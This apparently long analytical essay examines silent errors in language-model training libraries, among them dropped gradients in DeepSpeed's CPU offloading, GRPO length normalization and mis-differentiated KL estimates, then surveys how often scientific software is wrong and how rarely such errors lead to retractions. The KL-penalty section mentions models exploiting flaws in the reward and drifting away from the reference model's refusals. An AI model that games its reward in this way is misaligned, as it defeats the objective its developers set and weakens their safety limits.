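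Later researchers had even less reason to look for errors, because their baselines seemed to have been confirmed already. Prefix-RFT took its SFT baselines from LUFFY, and HPT reports trying to follow previous work as closely as possible. A reader who saw similar SFT scores in several papers might have taken them for independent measurements, when they were partly the same measurement repeated.

People saw symptoms of the errors but explained them in other ways. LUFFY reported that Llama could not follow the full set of instructions used with Qwen, and used a simpler prompt for it, as did later papers. After SFT with working code, Llama followed the full prompt without difficulty. Limozin and colleagues cautiously suggest that the earlier failure was a sign of undertraining, not a limit of the model. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) had also found that SFT followed by reinforcement learning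 did better than blending the two. But they questioned the rival methods for relying on only about 46,000 examples and did not suspect the weak baselines.

These explanations were sensible, and SRFT's learning rate shows that a bad setting can lower a score as much as a bug can. Someone whose only evidence is a low score will usually be right to suspect the settings before the library, which is why a bug in the library can last.

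### Nineteen months in the code

DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, from September 2024, introduced the error while repairing another fault in the same routine. The old code started counting micro-batches at 1 in the first update and at 0 in all later ones, and it copied gradients at the wrong moments. The new version corrected the counting but did not copy gradients back to CPU memory for the later micro-batches. The change credits two co-authors besides its main contributor, so several people had probably read the code before it was released in DeepSpeed version 0.15.2.

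The error was still present in version 0.18.9, where Limozin and colleagues identified it. Contributors had changed nearby code in the meantime without removing it. In the release after 0.16.9, they modified the same source file to reduce GPU memory use and corrected how DeepSpeed calculates the gradient norm under CPU offloading.

The fix moved one command out of its branch so that it ran after every micro-batch. The maintainers merged it around 12 April 2026, about 19 months after the error was introduced, and DeepSpeed 0.19.0 was the first release to include it. The fix was Limozin's first contribution to the project.

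According to DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, somebody had already pointed out the bug in a comment under the 2024 change. The discovery time was therefore shorter than 19 months, and a defender of Linus's Law could say that a stranger did find the error by reading the code, as Raymond predicted. But the comment did not lead to a repair. It was posted under a change that the maintainers had already accepted, where remarks are easy to overlook. The mean-of-means error in Transformers had a similar history, with a correct diagnosis on the tracker for more than a year. In both cases, inaction after the discovery prolonged the error as much as the delay in discovering it.

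An earlier crash in the same feature was handled differently. In January 2021, a user reported that CPU offloading and gradient accumulation failed when used together. In Lightrun's copy of the thread, another participant reproduces the failure and offers to investigate. Maintainers wrote three of the five comments, and the issue is closed. Because the crash was obvious, participants could discuss a fix without first having to establish that something was wrong.

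People have sometimes noticed silent faults in this part of DeepSpeed, however. Another issue copied by Lightrun comes from a user of Lightning, a separate training framework. Lightning had configured DeepSpeed for no gradient accumulation when accumulation was in use, so each new gradient overwrote the last. The user found this by following the gradients through DeepSpeed's source code. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* now warns that with a related mismatch between settings, "training continues silently with the wrong values".

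Two more silent gradient errors were found soon after Limozin's repair, and version 0.19.0 fixed both. In the first, the offloading code kept only the last gradient if a user computed several before an update without declaring them as accumulation steps. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* corrected this and added an automatic test to stop the April error from coming back.

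The second error affected a different optimizer, which added the last micro-batch's gradient only after the GPUs had averaged their results, so each GPU used its own version of that gradient instead of the average. The person who found it was trying different micro-batch sizes with the same total batch size and noticed that the loss curves drifted apart. DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* reports a ten-step test on a small model, in which the training losses of two settings that should have agreed ended 0.103 apart before the fix and 0.0002 apart after it.

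Raymond's argument predicts discoveries of this kind, but this one depended on one person running both settings and knowing that the curves should match. The mixed-policy papers compared two methods that were supposed to give different scores, so a gap between them could not have signaled an error in the same way.

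## The view that most of these errors matter little

People who think most of these errors matter little can still accept that silent errors are common and that some last for years. They would say that users miss them partly because the effects are so small. Limozin and colleagues found two errors, and their Qwen models lost fewer than six points even with both present. Researchers who planted faults in training code also found that some of the models were unharmed, and OpenAI found no clear harm from mistakes in its own training.

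One reason to expect this tolerance is that a single batch gives only a rough estimate of the best direction, and later batches compensate for its inaccuracy. An error that leaves the average direction about right therefore tends to slow learning without redirecting it. Another reason is that people adjust their settings until the results look good, which may cancel out an error they know nothing about. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes a case in GRPO where dividing the loss by the sample size multiplies every update by the wrong constant, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

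Defenders of this view also argue that many alleged errors are design choices, and that developers should judge training code by the measured behaviour of the models it produces. They say that if a model does well on every relevant test, a gap in the derivation behind its training code does not make the model worse.

So the view makes two claims, that an alleged error may not be one and that a real error may do little harm. Neither is true of DeepSpeed's dropped gradients, which clearly lowered scores and which nobody seems to have defended as a choice. Other cases are less clear, and they depend on what makes a computation an error in the first place. There are at least four possible tests:

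1. The code departs from the formula in the paper it implements.
2. It departs from the library's documentation.
3. It departs from what its authors meant to compute.
4. It departs from what its users need.

### Equal weight per example or per token

In a Hacker News discussion of Unsloth's post about gradient accumulation, the user xcodevn wrote that the old behaviour was "a feature, not a bug". It gave every example equal weight, whereas the fix gives every token equal weight. A developer might reasonably prefer the old weighting when teaching a model to refuse in one sentence, for example, so that long essays in the same dataset don't outweigh those short answers.

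Another user replied that this was hardly a choice, because training with the fix maximises the probability of the data. They said the unfixed code fairly arbitrarily raises some probabilities to powers above one and others to powers below one. Daniel Han of Unsloth pointed out that full-batch training already weighted tokens equally, so gradient accumulation had to do the same to match it.

A bigger problem with the defence is that the old code gave examples equal weight only if each micro-batch held exactly one. If two answers of 10 and 90 tokens were in separate micro-batches, each accounted for half of the update, but if they shared a micro-batch, the short one accounted for a tenth. A user who bought a larger GPU and doubled the micro-batch size would have changed the training objective without knowing it, and it is hard to imagine anyone choosing to have the objective depend on micro-batch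 size.

Comparing the code with a paper's formula doesn't help much here, because a paper can report an average loss without specifying whether the average is over tokens or examples. The documentation and the developers' intent both count against the old code, since Hugging Face documented that the update would be the same as for one large batch, and the project's automatic tests checked for this. Users' needs don't decide the question, but even a user who wanted every example weighted equally would need code that did so at every micro-batch size.

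The documentation test is weak because developers can pass it by writing the discrepancy down without fixing it. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists TRL settings for reproducing published methods. According to a note in the August 2026 version, one of these recipes averages the loss over the tokens in each batch, but not over the whole accumulated batch. The calculation is much the same as in the 2024 error, but users can now read about it in advance.

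### GRPO's length normalization

GRPO's original loss was

L = −(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ lᵢ,ₜ

where G is the number of answers sampled for a prompt, |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and lᵢ,ₜ is the contribution of token t, which depends mainly on the answer's advantage. Because of the division by |oᵢ|, each token counts for less in a long answer than in a short one.

Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Training pushes down each token of the short answer with a weight of 1/100 and each token of the long one with a weight of 1/1,000. Longer wrong answers are therefore penalised less per token, so the model can learn to make its wrong answers longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this may help explain why answers grew steadily longer when DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model. The paper's alternative,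 Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the answer's length.

Under the formula test, the same division by length is correct in a GRPO trainer but an error in a PPO trainer, because only GRPO's published formula includes it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found this division in several popular PPO implementations, including those in OpenRLHF and verl, and described the resulting bias as unintended. Developers may have carried the habit over from packed pretraining data, where dividing by length does no more harm than the mean-of-means error did.

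Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, traced the code histories of seven reinforcement learning libraries and found that TRL changed its GRPO trainer's default in August 2025. The trainer now divides the loss by the total number of tokens in all the answers, so anyone who runs it with default settings doesn't get GRPO as published. Hugging Face explains that this reduces the length bias without fully removing it, and offers the original formula and Dr. GRPO's as options. The formula test would count the change as an error, but the documentation describes it and gives a reason, so it is better understood as a design choice.

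Other libraries have also made the normalization configurable. Pan found Dr. GRPO in six of the seven libraries. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* lists the options that turn on Dr. GRPO, and Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* marks the original formula "not recommended".

It is less clear that users need the change. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* compared the two methods for training agents that answer questions by searching, and found no clear gain from Dr. GRPO. The paper left open why the normalization made so little difference. The result supports the third view on both counts, at least for GRPO. The errors in the PPO trainers are harder to excuse, because a researcher who reported a PPO result would have described a different loss from the one the code computed.

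### Why differentiating an estimate of the KL divergence fails

The KL penalty is the hardest of the three cases, and the one with the most direct bearing on safety. It penalises the divergence between the trained model π and the reference model ρ

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/ρ(y)]

where the sum runs over every possible answer y. No computer could list them all, so the code samples some answers and averages an estimate. The simplest estimate is

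k₁ = log(π/ρ)

GRPO uses another, which John Schulman, one of PPO's inventors, described in a blog post:

k₃ = log(π/ρ) + ρ/π − 1

The extra term, ρ/π − 1, averages to zero over the model's own answers. Both estimates are therefore correct on average, but k₃ usually varies less from sample to sample.

GRPO code puts k₃ in the loss and lets PyTorch differentiate it automatically. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that this doesn't produce the gradient of the divergence. The reason is the product rule. If k is an estimate with the right average, then

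∇KL = Σ π(y) ∇k(y) + Σ k(y) ∇π(y)

The first sum comes from how the estimate for each answer changes with the weights, and the second from how the probability of sampling each answer changes. PyTorch computes only the first sum because the answers are already fixed data when it differentiates the loss.

A model with just two possible answers, A and B, is enough to show the effect. Let its probabilities be (0.8, 0.2) and the reference's (0.5, 0.5). A single weight controls the model, the logit θ, which is the logarithm of the odds of A. A small increase in θ raises log π(A) at a rate of 0.2 and lowers log π(B) at a rate of 0.8. The correct gradient is

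0.8 × 0.2 × log(0.8/0.2) = 0.16 × 1.386 = 0.222

It is positive, so minimising the divergence lowers θ and moves the model back towards even odds. The next table shows the result of differentiating the estimates instead.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Average over the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| k₁ | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| Gradient of k₁ | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| k₃ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |
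| Gradient of k₃ | 0.075 | 1.2 | 0.300 |

Both estimates average 0.193, the true divergence, but neither gradient averages 0.222. The gradient of k₁ averages zero for any model, because probabilities sum to one and raising some must lower others. A penalty that uses this gradient adds noise to training and, on average, doesn't pull the model back.

The gradient of k₃ averages 0.300, which is the gradient of KL(ρ, π), the divergence with the two models swapped. The logarithm in k₃ again contributes zero. The remaining term, ρ/π, has gradient −(ρ/π)∇log π. Averaging over the model's answers multiplies this by π, which cancels the π in the denominator and leaves −Σ ρ ∇log π. Since ρ doesn't change during training, this is the gradient of the swapped divergence, which equals −(0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.3.

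Tang and Munos call this pull towards the reference incidental. It comes entirely from the part of k₃ that reduces noise, and a programmer could multiply that part by any number without changing the estimate's average. Multiplying it by one half would halve the gradient to 0.15, and multiplying it by zero would remove the penalty. The training log would show an average divergence of 0.193 in each case, so nobody could detect the change from that figure.

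Half the square of log(π/ρ) is a less accurate estimate, averaging 0.172 in the example, which is too low, but its gradient averages the correct 0.222. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses k₃ for the value and the squared estimate for the gradient.

### A bug or a design

Tang and Munos describe the mistake as a bug rather than a design choice, and name TRL and another library, Open Instruct, among the projects it might affect. Yet the code passes the formula test, because the pseudocode in the GRPO paper also differentiates k₃. It also passes the documentation test, because Hugging Face prints the formula for k₃ and correctly describes the term as a penalty for moving away from the reference. A user who took "KL divergence" literally would still be misled about which divergence the trainer minimises.

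The best evidence about intent comes from DeepSeek, whose researchers introduced GRPO. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's report on a later model, corrects the estimate by multiplying k₃ by the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. If the model has not changed since then, the ratio is 1 and the estimate keeps its value, but the ratio's gradient supplies the missing second sum. In the example, this adds −0.078, which changes the total from 0.300 to 0.222.

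According to the report, the correction removes systematic errors and helps training converge, and the original estimate is worst when the current model gives a sampled token a much lower probability than the reference does. The factor ρ/π is then very large, reaching 500 for a token with a probability of 0.001 under the current model and 0.5 under the reference. DeepSeek would have had little reason to make this change if it had wanted the swapped divergence, though it may have looked closely at the gradient only after seeing unstable runs. In June 2026, TRL offered the correction as an option that was off by default, and by August it was on by default.

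### When the difference shows

When the model is close to the reference, the two divergences are almost the same. If the model's probabilities were (0.55, 0.45) instead of (0.8, 0.2), the correct gradient would be 0.0497 and the swapped one 0.05. The harm from swapping them should therefore depend on how far training takes the model from its starting point.

Tang and Munos tested this first on a toy problem with 100 possible answers. Differentiating k₁ let the divergence grow over time. Differentiating k₃ reduced it, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, k₃ led to a different final policy from the one the stated objective called for.

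They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems. The correct gradient and the k₃ gradient gave about the same reward for a given divergence, probably because the model stayed close to the reference. In a second experiment, which started far from the reference, they trained an eight-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model by minimising the divergence between them. The divergence fell steadily with the correct gradient but hardly moved with k₃.

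Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of applying the penalty in *A Comedy of Estimators*, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and again mathematics problems. Code can put the estimate in the loss, as GRPO does, or subtract it from the reward, as PPO does. Subtracting it from the reward yields only the second sum in the product rule. For k₁ this is the whole gradient, because the first sum is zero. The middle column of the table shows each method applied to the two-answer example.

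| Estimate and where the code puts it | Average gradient (correct: 0.222) | Training in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ in the reward | 0.222 | Stable, with higher test scores |
| k₁ in the loss | 0 | Unstable in several runs |
| k₃ in the reward | −0.078 | Partial or complete collapse |
| k₃ in the loss | 0.300 | Stable, with lower test scores |

The example helps explain the collapse. With k₃ in the reward, the gradient has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the model away from the reference. Shah and colleagues, who saw the collapse at every penalty strength they tried, attribute it to high bias and variance. An error this bad would soon be noticed, but GRPO's version could go unnoticed for a long time because it trains smoothly and gives a respectable result.

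That result was still worse than it should have been. Moving from k₃ in the loss to k₁ in the reward gave Qwen average relative gains of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training topic. Llama gained 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

It is unclear why this study found a difference where Tang and Munos found none with a similar model. Shah and colleagues used penalties at least 50 times stronger than the one in the earlier comparison, and they scored finished models on new questions instead of plotting reward during training. Their two methods also differ in more than the direction of the divergence. Putting the penalty in the reward penalizes each token for any later divergence it leads to, whereas GRPO's loss penalizes each token separately. The gains could come from either change. Shah and colleagues measured the swapped divergence and the variety of the models'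 output, and neither explained the gap in scores.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, argue that the mathematically complete penalty, which also penalizes a token for everything that follows it, doesn't help when the model reasons at length and the rewards are reliable. They recommend penalizing each token separately, even though the alternative "may seem more 'correct'" for the stated objective. They still want each token's penalty to have the right gradient, which k₃ in the loss does not provide.

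These errors may matter more when training other kinds of language model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested the estimates on models that fill in a whole text gradually instead of writing it word by word. Training was unstable with k₃, and the model drifted unchecked with k₁ in the loss. Training stayed smooth with the squared estimate.

Pan's history of NVIDIA's NeMo-RL library shows how hard it is to tell from measured behaviour whether an error matters. In June 2025 a developer added Tang and Munos's correction as an optional setting, then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. A year later, a fix to the library's KL calculation made the corrected gradient standard in every run with a KL penalty. Leaving the correction out in 2025 was right if code is judged only by its effect on scores, but a test on a model that stays near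 the reference model could not have shown what the correction does for one that moves far away.

### A limit not enforced as written

A safety researcher could object that the KL penalty limits how far training may change a model. According to Shah and colleagues, it guards against reward over-optimization, where the model exploits flaws in the reward, and against forgetting what the reference model could do. A developer who reports the penalty's strength is telling readers that training was held to a certain limit. Code that used k₁ in the loss imposed no limit, and code that used k₃ there imposed a different one.

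How much the swapped penalty differs from the intended one depends on how the model's behaviour has changed. Suppose that the reference model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 0.1% of the time, and that the reward has pushed the new model to 10%. In a two-answer model of this choice, the intended penalty has a gradient of 0.42 and the swapped one only 0.10, so the swapped penalty opposes the new behaviour about a quarter as strongly as it should. If instead the reference refuses a request half the time and the new model only 1% of the time, the intended gradient is 0.045 and the swapped one 0.49. GRPO's swapped penalty protects the old refusals better on average, but almost all of its gradient comes from the 1% of answers in which the model still refuses, so a batch without any refusals would provide almost none. Because the swapped penalty is weaker in the first case and stronger in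 the second, a developer could not correct it just by raising β.

The usual reply is that many people now train without a KL penalty, as TRL's GRPO trainer does by default. Hugging Face's settings for reproducing published methods use a penalty strength of zero for DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, and only 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2. Pan read the technical reports of 13 open models with at least 100 billion parameters and found that four had removed the penalty. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, on predicting what a piece of code does, training without a penalty worked best. If developers can drop the penalty and still get good models, its exact gradient can hardly matter much.

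This reply is convincing for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and the model has fewer flaws in the reward to exploit. Even there, however, Shah and colleagues found that runs without a penalty became unstable when generation lagged several updates behind training, and that either k₁ in the reward or k₃ in the loss steadied them. The reply is weaker for training on human preferences, where the reward model is an imperfect estimate of those preferences. Zhang and Ba draw the same distinction, describing the penalty as a defence against reward hacking in alignment training and as a way to preserve the base model's abilities in reasoning training.

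A developer who wrongly believes that the penalty is working also has less reason to test for drift or stop training early than one who sets β to zero and knows that nothing holds the model near the reference. Tests would reveal the problem only if they covered the behaviour that had drifted, and Qwen's largest losses were on subjects outside its training. Neither Tang and Munos nor Shah and colleagues tested refusals or honesty, or trained against a reward model learned from human preferences.

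## How often scientific software is wrong, and how often papers are retracted for it

Limozin and colleagues tracked down DeepSpeed's error using a second library that gave a different result. Nobody knows how many similar errors remain in code that has never been compared with anything, and the three views rest on very different assumptions about the number. Training libraries are only a few years old, so their record is short. Geologists, chemists and biologists have depended on shared programs for much longer, and a few people have tried to measure how often those programs are wrong.

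### Faults in working code

*The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) reports two studies that ran side by side in the early 1990s. For one, the software researcher Les Hatton collected code that companies, government agencies and universities were already using. He gathered 55 Fortran packages (3.3 million lines) and 68 C packages (1.9 million lines) from fields as different as nuclear engineering and databases. An automatic tool checked the code, without running it, for about 100 kinds of misuse of the language, such as using a variable before giving it a value.

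Hatton rated each kind of fault by its chance of eventually causing a failure, and counted those above 50% as serious. The Fortran programs had about 12 serious faults per 1,000 executable lines. For C, Hatton gives about eight in the paper's conclusions, but one per 205 lines, or about five per 1,000, when comparing the two languages. The rates had no visible connection with the field or with how dangerous a failure would be. One nuclear engineering package had 140 faults per 1,000 lines, even with the milder kinds counted only in part, and Hatton likened its output to random numbers.

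A fault of this kind may never do any harm. *The quality and reliability of scientific software* (Hatton, 1993) acknowledged that an earlier survey did not address the effect on users, who would say that their software works "anyway". That is close to the third view. The rates also transfer poorly to training libraries. Most of that code is in Python, which stops with an error message if a variable has no value or a call has the wrong number of arguments, so many of Hatton's silent faults would be crashes in Python. And a tool that checks for misuse of the language would have missed the mean-of-means error, since both divisions were legal code.

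### Nine programs, one dataset

Hatton's other study is more relevant to silent errors. Oil companies look for oil by sending sound into the ground and recording the echoes, which a program turns into a picture of the rock layers in about 30 mathematical steps. Because the companies competed and kept their code secret, each had written its own version of the same published algorithms. Hatton and Andy Roberts, of Enterprise Oil, had nine of the packages process the same recording, with a 46-page document specifying the order of the steps and every setting. A typical package had 750,000 lines of code, and the test used perhaps 150,000 of them.

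They compared the outputs after each of 14 published algorithms, measuring the packages' average distance from their common mean. The packages agreed to within 0.001% after reading the data from tape, which is as close as the number format allows. By the fourth comparison the spread was around 8%, and even a 5% spread was visible to the eye. Between the sixth and tenth comparisons it was mostly 30 to 100%. A compression step reduced it to about 20%, but it was back to around 100% at the stage where a geologist would look at the picture.

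The packages agreed to six significant figures at the start and only one at the end, but geologists relied on two or three. Several experienced geologists confirmed that the nine pictures supported different conclusions about where the oil was, and Hatton remarks that the difference could put a $20 million well in the wrong place.

Two programs can disagree without either being wrong, so Hatton needed separate evidence of errors. Many outputs were shifted by one or two time steps, which usually means a programmer started counting from the wrong number. Hatton corrected for these shifts before calculating the spread, so the percentages exclude them. Rounding did not explain the differences between packages either, because a single package's results matched to four figures across different machines and compilers. In several cases Hatton and Roberts told the developers about a discrepancy, and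 each time the developers found a fault that had been in the package for some time. Correcting the fault removed the discrepancy.

Several cases are too few to establish how much of the total spread came from faults. Still, these were commercial products from companies with testing policies, and wide use by paying customers had not removed the errors. A defender of Linus's Law could answer that outsiders couldn't read the code. But because the companies kept their code secret, there were also nine independent versions to compare, which scientists who share one program do not have.

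No package was consistently the outlier, so a company comparing its output with one rival's would have learned that something was wrong but not which program to fix. The packages' results also fell into clusters, which Wilson (2021), in *How Reliable is Scientific Software?*, takes to mean that different developers make similar mistakes. So although the agreement between the repaired OpenRLHF and verl is strong evidence that both are right, the two teams could share a misunderstanding.

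The packages also ran 20 company-specific algorithms, which did the same physical job but were defined less precisely. The spread was two to seven times as large for these algorithms. Papers that report an average loss without saying how it was averaged are similarly imprecise.

Newer comparisons of this sort have given similar results. Wilson describes a 2019 project on five programs that turn sonar echoes into maps of the seafloor. From the same data, such programs can produce maps that differ by more than 5 decibels, roughly a factor of three in intensity. The developers supplied results from two early stages of processing, and these already differed widely. Some of the differences came from how each program did its calculations and others from different scientific assumptions, so some of the disagreement was due to design choices.

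### An estimate made of guesses

Soergel (2015), in *Rampant software errors may undermine scientific results*, tried to get from faults in code to wrong results in papers. The estimate multiplies five numbers:

errors in a result = lines of code × share of lines that run × errors per line × chance that an error changes the result meaningfully × chance that the wrong result looks plausible

David Soergel worked through two scenarios.

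| Assumption | Medium-sized biology analysis | Small analysis, carefully tested |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of lines that run | 20% | 100% |
| Errors per 1,000 lines | 10 | 1 |
| Chance that an error changes the result | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the wrong result looks plausible | 10% | 50% |
| Expected errors in the result | 2 | 0.05 |

In the larger analysis, 20,000 lines run and contain 200 errors. Twenty of those change the result, and two of the twenty leave it plausible. Soergel puts the chance of a wrong output at "effectively 100%". That is a little high. An average of two such errors gives a 1 − e⁻², or 86%, chance of at least one if errors occur independently. The same formula gives 5% for the small analysis, where a larger share of wrong results are plausible because testing has already removed the absurd ones.

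The error rate has some support, since Soergel cites a textbook figure of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines for industry as a whole. The last two chances have none, and Soergel calls the inputs "rank speculation". The answer depends heavily on these two chances. If only 1% of errors change the result of the larger analysis, instead of 10%, the expected number falls to 0.2 and the chance of a wrong output to 18%. At 0.1%, the chance is 2%. People who agree about the code can therefore get either a reassuring or an alarming answer from this formula, depending on how much they think errors matter.

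Soergel argues for a high value. In a laboratory, a slightly wrong concentration gives a slightly wrong measurement, but a sign error or a misaligned column in a program tends to corrupt every data point. OpenAI's flipped reward fits this description. The mean-of-means error fits less well, because it changed every update but lowered performance by less than a point in Limozin and colleagues' runs. One of Soergel's own examples is an error that improved results. Biologists compare proteins using a table of scores called BLOSUM62. In 2008, "BLOSUM62 miscalculations improve search performance" reported that the table's numbers were miscalculated, which nobody had noticed for 15 years.

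In a later paper, *Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, Hatton similarly writes that researchers have measured the density of defects with some success, but that the effects of those defects are much harder to quantify.

### Structures built in a mirror

Retractions start with results that somebody has found to be wrong. The best-known case involving software is Geoffrey Chang's. Between 2001 and 2005, his group at the Scripps Research Institute published five papers on the structures of proteins that carry substances through cell membranes. To find such a structure, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and record pairs of spots whose brightness differs slightly. They use these differences to help calculate a map of the electrons in the crystal, then fit the protein's chain of atoms into it. A program written in Chang's laboratory swapped the two members of each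 pair, which reversed the sign of every difference.

In 2006 Kaspar Locher and Roger Dawson, in Zurich, published the structure of a related protein that didn't match Chang's. Chang retracted the papers, about five years after the first appeared. By then other scientists had cited them 729 times, and some researchers had reportedly been suspicious, according to *retractions unsettle structural bio* in The Scientist. Biochemical results had conflicted with the structures all along. Petsko (2007), in *And the second shall be first*, describes scientists who could not publish results because they contradicted the structures, and one whose grant application failed for the same reason.

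Specialists disagreed about whether the program fully explained the error. The crystallographer Brian Matthews pointed out in 2007 that reversed differences, combined with the correct positions of the crystal's heavy atoms, give a map nobody could interpret. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, tested this by reversing the sign in data from two other proteins. Standard software then found mirror-image positions for the heavy atoms as well. The two reversals were consistent with each other, much as the two flipped signs in OpenAI's 2019 run kept GPT-2's English fluent. The resulting map was a mirror image of the correct one, with almost identical quality statistics.

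The flip could go unnoticed at first, but Jeffrey did not think that explained five wrong papers. Protein helices turn in one direction, so a real chain will not fit a mirror-image map, and in sharp data the mismatch would be hard to miss. Chang's first data were blurred enough to hide the direction of the helices, but the fit was still poor. The group attributed this to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once, which improved the fit score. They also left out weak data, which improves the score too. In Jeffrey's judgement, the group seems to have put getting a publishable score ahead of checking the model against the map.

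This is the same pattern as in the mixed-policy papers, where people saw a symptom of undertraining and attributed it to Llama. It also makes the case hard to count. Jeffrey had no access to the source code of the program blamed in the retractions, and much of the fault lay in decisions that correcting the program would not have changed.

### Missing people and unsorted files

Amelia Karraker and Kenzie Latham used 20 years of survey data on 2,717 marriages and concluded that older couples were more likely to divorce when the wife became seriously ill, but not when the husband did. The University of Michigan announced the finding in *'Til sickness do us part* on 1 May 2014, and newspapers reported it. A journal published the paper in March 2015.

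I-Fen Lin and Susan Brown, at Bowling Green State University, were working on a similar question and could not reproduce the high divorce rate (Divorce Magazine, 2015). The cause was one line of the study's statistical code, which Retraction Watch's *To our horror* (2015) prints beside the corrected version. The line recorded a divorce if the change in either spouse's marital record was not equal to zero. When people left the survey, the software stored their change as a missing value, which is not equal to zero, so the study counted dropouts as divorces. The corrected line also requires that neither value is missing.

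Karraker and Latham immediately told the journal, which retracted the paper in July, four months after publication and nearly 15 months after the announcement. In the corrected paper, the difference between husbands and wives remained only for heart disease, according to Retraction Watch's *Divorce study felled by a coding error gets a second chance* (2015).

The third case involves shared code and is the closest to a training library. Chemists identify a new molecule partly by comparing its measured magnetic resonance signals with calculated ones. For several years, many of them did part of the calculation with Python scripts known by the names of two of their authors, Willoughby and Hoye. The scripts read a folder of files and relied on the computer listing them in alphabetical order, which Windows does but Linux and macOS do not guarantee. If the files were in another order, the scripts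 could combine numbers that did not belong together, without warning.

In 2019 Neupane and colleagues reported the fault after they used the scripts on compounds from a cyanobacterium and got different answers on different computers. The scripts had been public since 2014, so the fault took about five years to find. According to press reports, hundreds of studies might be affected. Fixing the scripts only required sorting the list. Because the order depended on the computer, some users had always got correct results, and each user saw only one answer.

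In all three cases, somebody looked for a cause in the code only after noticing that a number disagreed with one from a new experiment, a separate analysis or another operating system. Other errors are found when researchers return to their own work. Retraction Watch has reported on a psychologist who found a mistake while preparing a follow-up to a 2021 paper, and on a Dutch team that retracted and replaced a 2015 paper because a coding error had reversed its finding. A published training run gets this kind of check only if someone builds on it closely enough to run it again.

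### A shared tool whose users stayed in print

In brain imaging, software problems affected many papers but led to few retractions. Researchers divide a brain scan into many thousands of small volumes (voxels) and look for clusters that respond to a task. Some clusters appear by chance, so the software has to estimate how large a cluster must be to count as a real effect. *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) tested three popular packages on scans of people at rest, who were performing no task. At the usual threshold, about 5% of the analyses should have reported an effect, but with some settings up to 70% did.

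Most of the excess came from a statistical assumption about how neighbouring cells resemble each other, which all three packages made in some form. One package also had a 15-year-old bug. Its program for setting the cluster size searched too small an image, so it underestimated how many clusters to expect by chance. The maintainers fixed the bug in 2015, while the study was in preparation.

The test worked because Eklund and colleagues knew what a correct program would report. It needed no new scans, and anyone could have done something similar years earlier. Afterwards, most researchers who had used the packages left their papers as they were, for respectable reasons. Many had used stricter thresholds or had effects strong enough to survive a correction, and checking meant finding old data and analysing it again. But anyone judging the software's reliability by retractions would have seen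 almost no sign of a problem.

### Counting retraction notices

Journals retracted over 10,000 papers in 2023, according to *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026). Few of the notices concern software. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined 12,651 retracted papers and found that 27% of the notices mentioned errors or unreliable results, a category that includes every kind of laboratory mistake. Fake papers and manipulated peer review accounted for 22%, and altered or duplicated images for 17%.

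*The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* (Baldridge, Bellinger and colleagues, 2024) examined 884 retraction notices for clinical research papers published between January 2011 and January 2020, excluding cases of gross misconduct. Of these notices, 28% described problems in preparing or analysing data, the group in which coding errors would fall, and 42% described problems in generating or acquiring data. Some of the analysis errors were simple, such as a swapped label that exchanged the treated and untreated groups. Other errors can't be classified because some notices give no more detail than "serious scientific errors". Of the papers that the team could read in full, 38% did not name the statistical software.

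The median time from publication to retraction was one year, compared with five years for Chang's error, but the median for all errors must be longer. The team took its records from a database as it stood in March 2020. An error in a 2019 paper could therefore be in the sample only if somebody had found it within about a year, and an error that takes 15 years to find could not be in it at all. Since some errors are never found, the median for all errors may not exist.

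Schindler, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Retracted articles use less free and open-source software and cite it worse*, searched 1,924 retraction notices and 3,271 retracted articles for mentions of software. They identified retractions due to software errors or misuse. They also compared the retracted articles with others of the same year, field and journal rank, and found that the retracted ones used less open-source software. This is consistent with open code getting more checking, but careful researchers may also prefer open tools. Some papers are also retracted for fraud, which isn't evidence about the quality of their software.

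Computer science is the field closest to training libraries, and its retraction notices often don't explain what went wrong. Shepperd and Yousefi (2023), in *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science*, found that 56% of the notices gave little or no reason, compared with 26% in other fields. Only 1.0% cited a problem with the analysis, compared with 3.1% in other fields. Publishers had retracted about 0.08% of computer science papers, which implies that about eight papers in a million had been retracted for faulty analysis. Even if every unexplained retraction had been for faulty analysis, the rate would be below one in 2,000.

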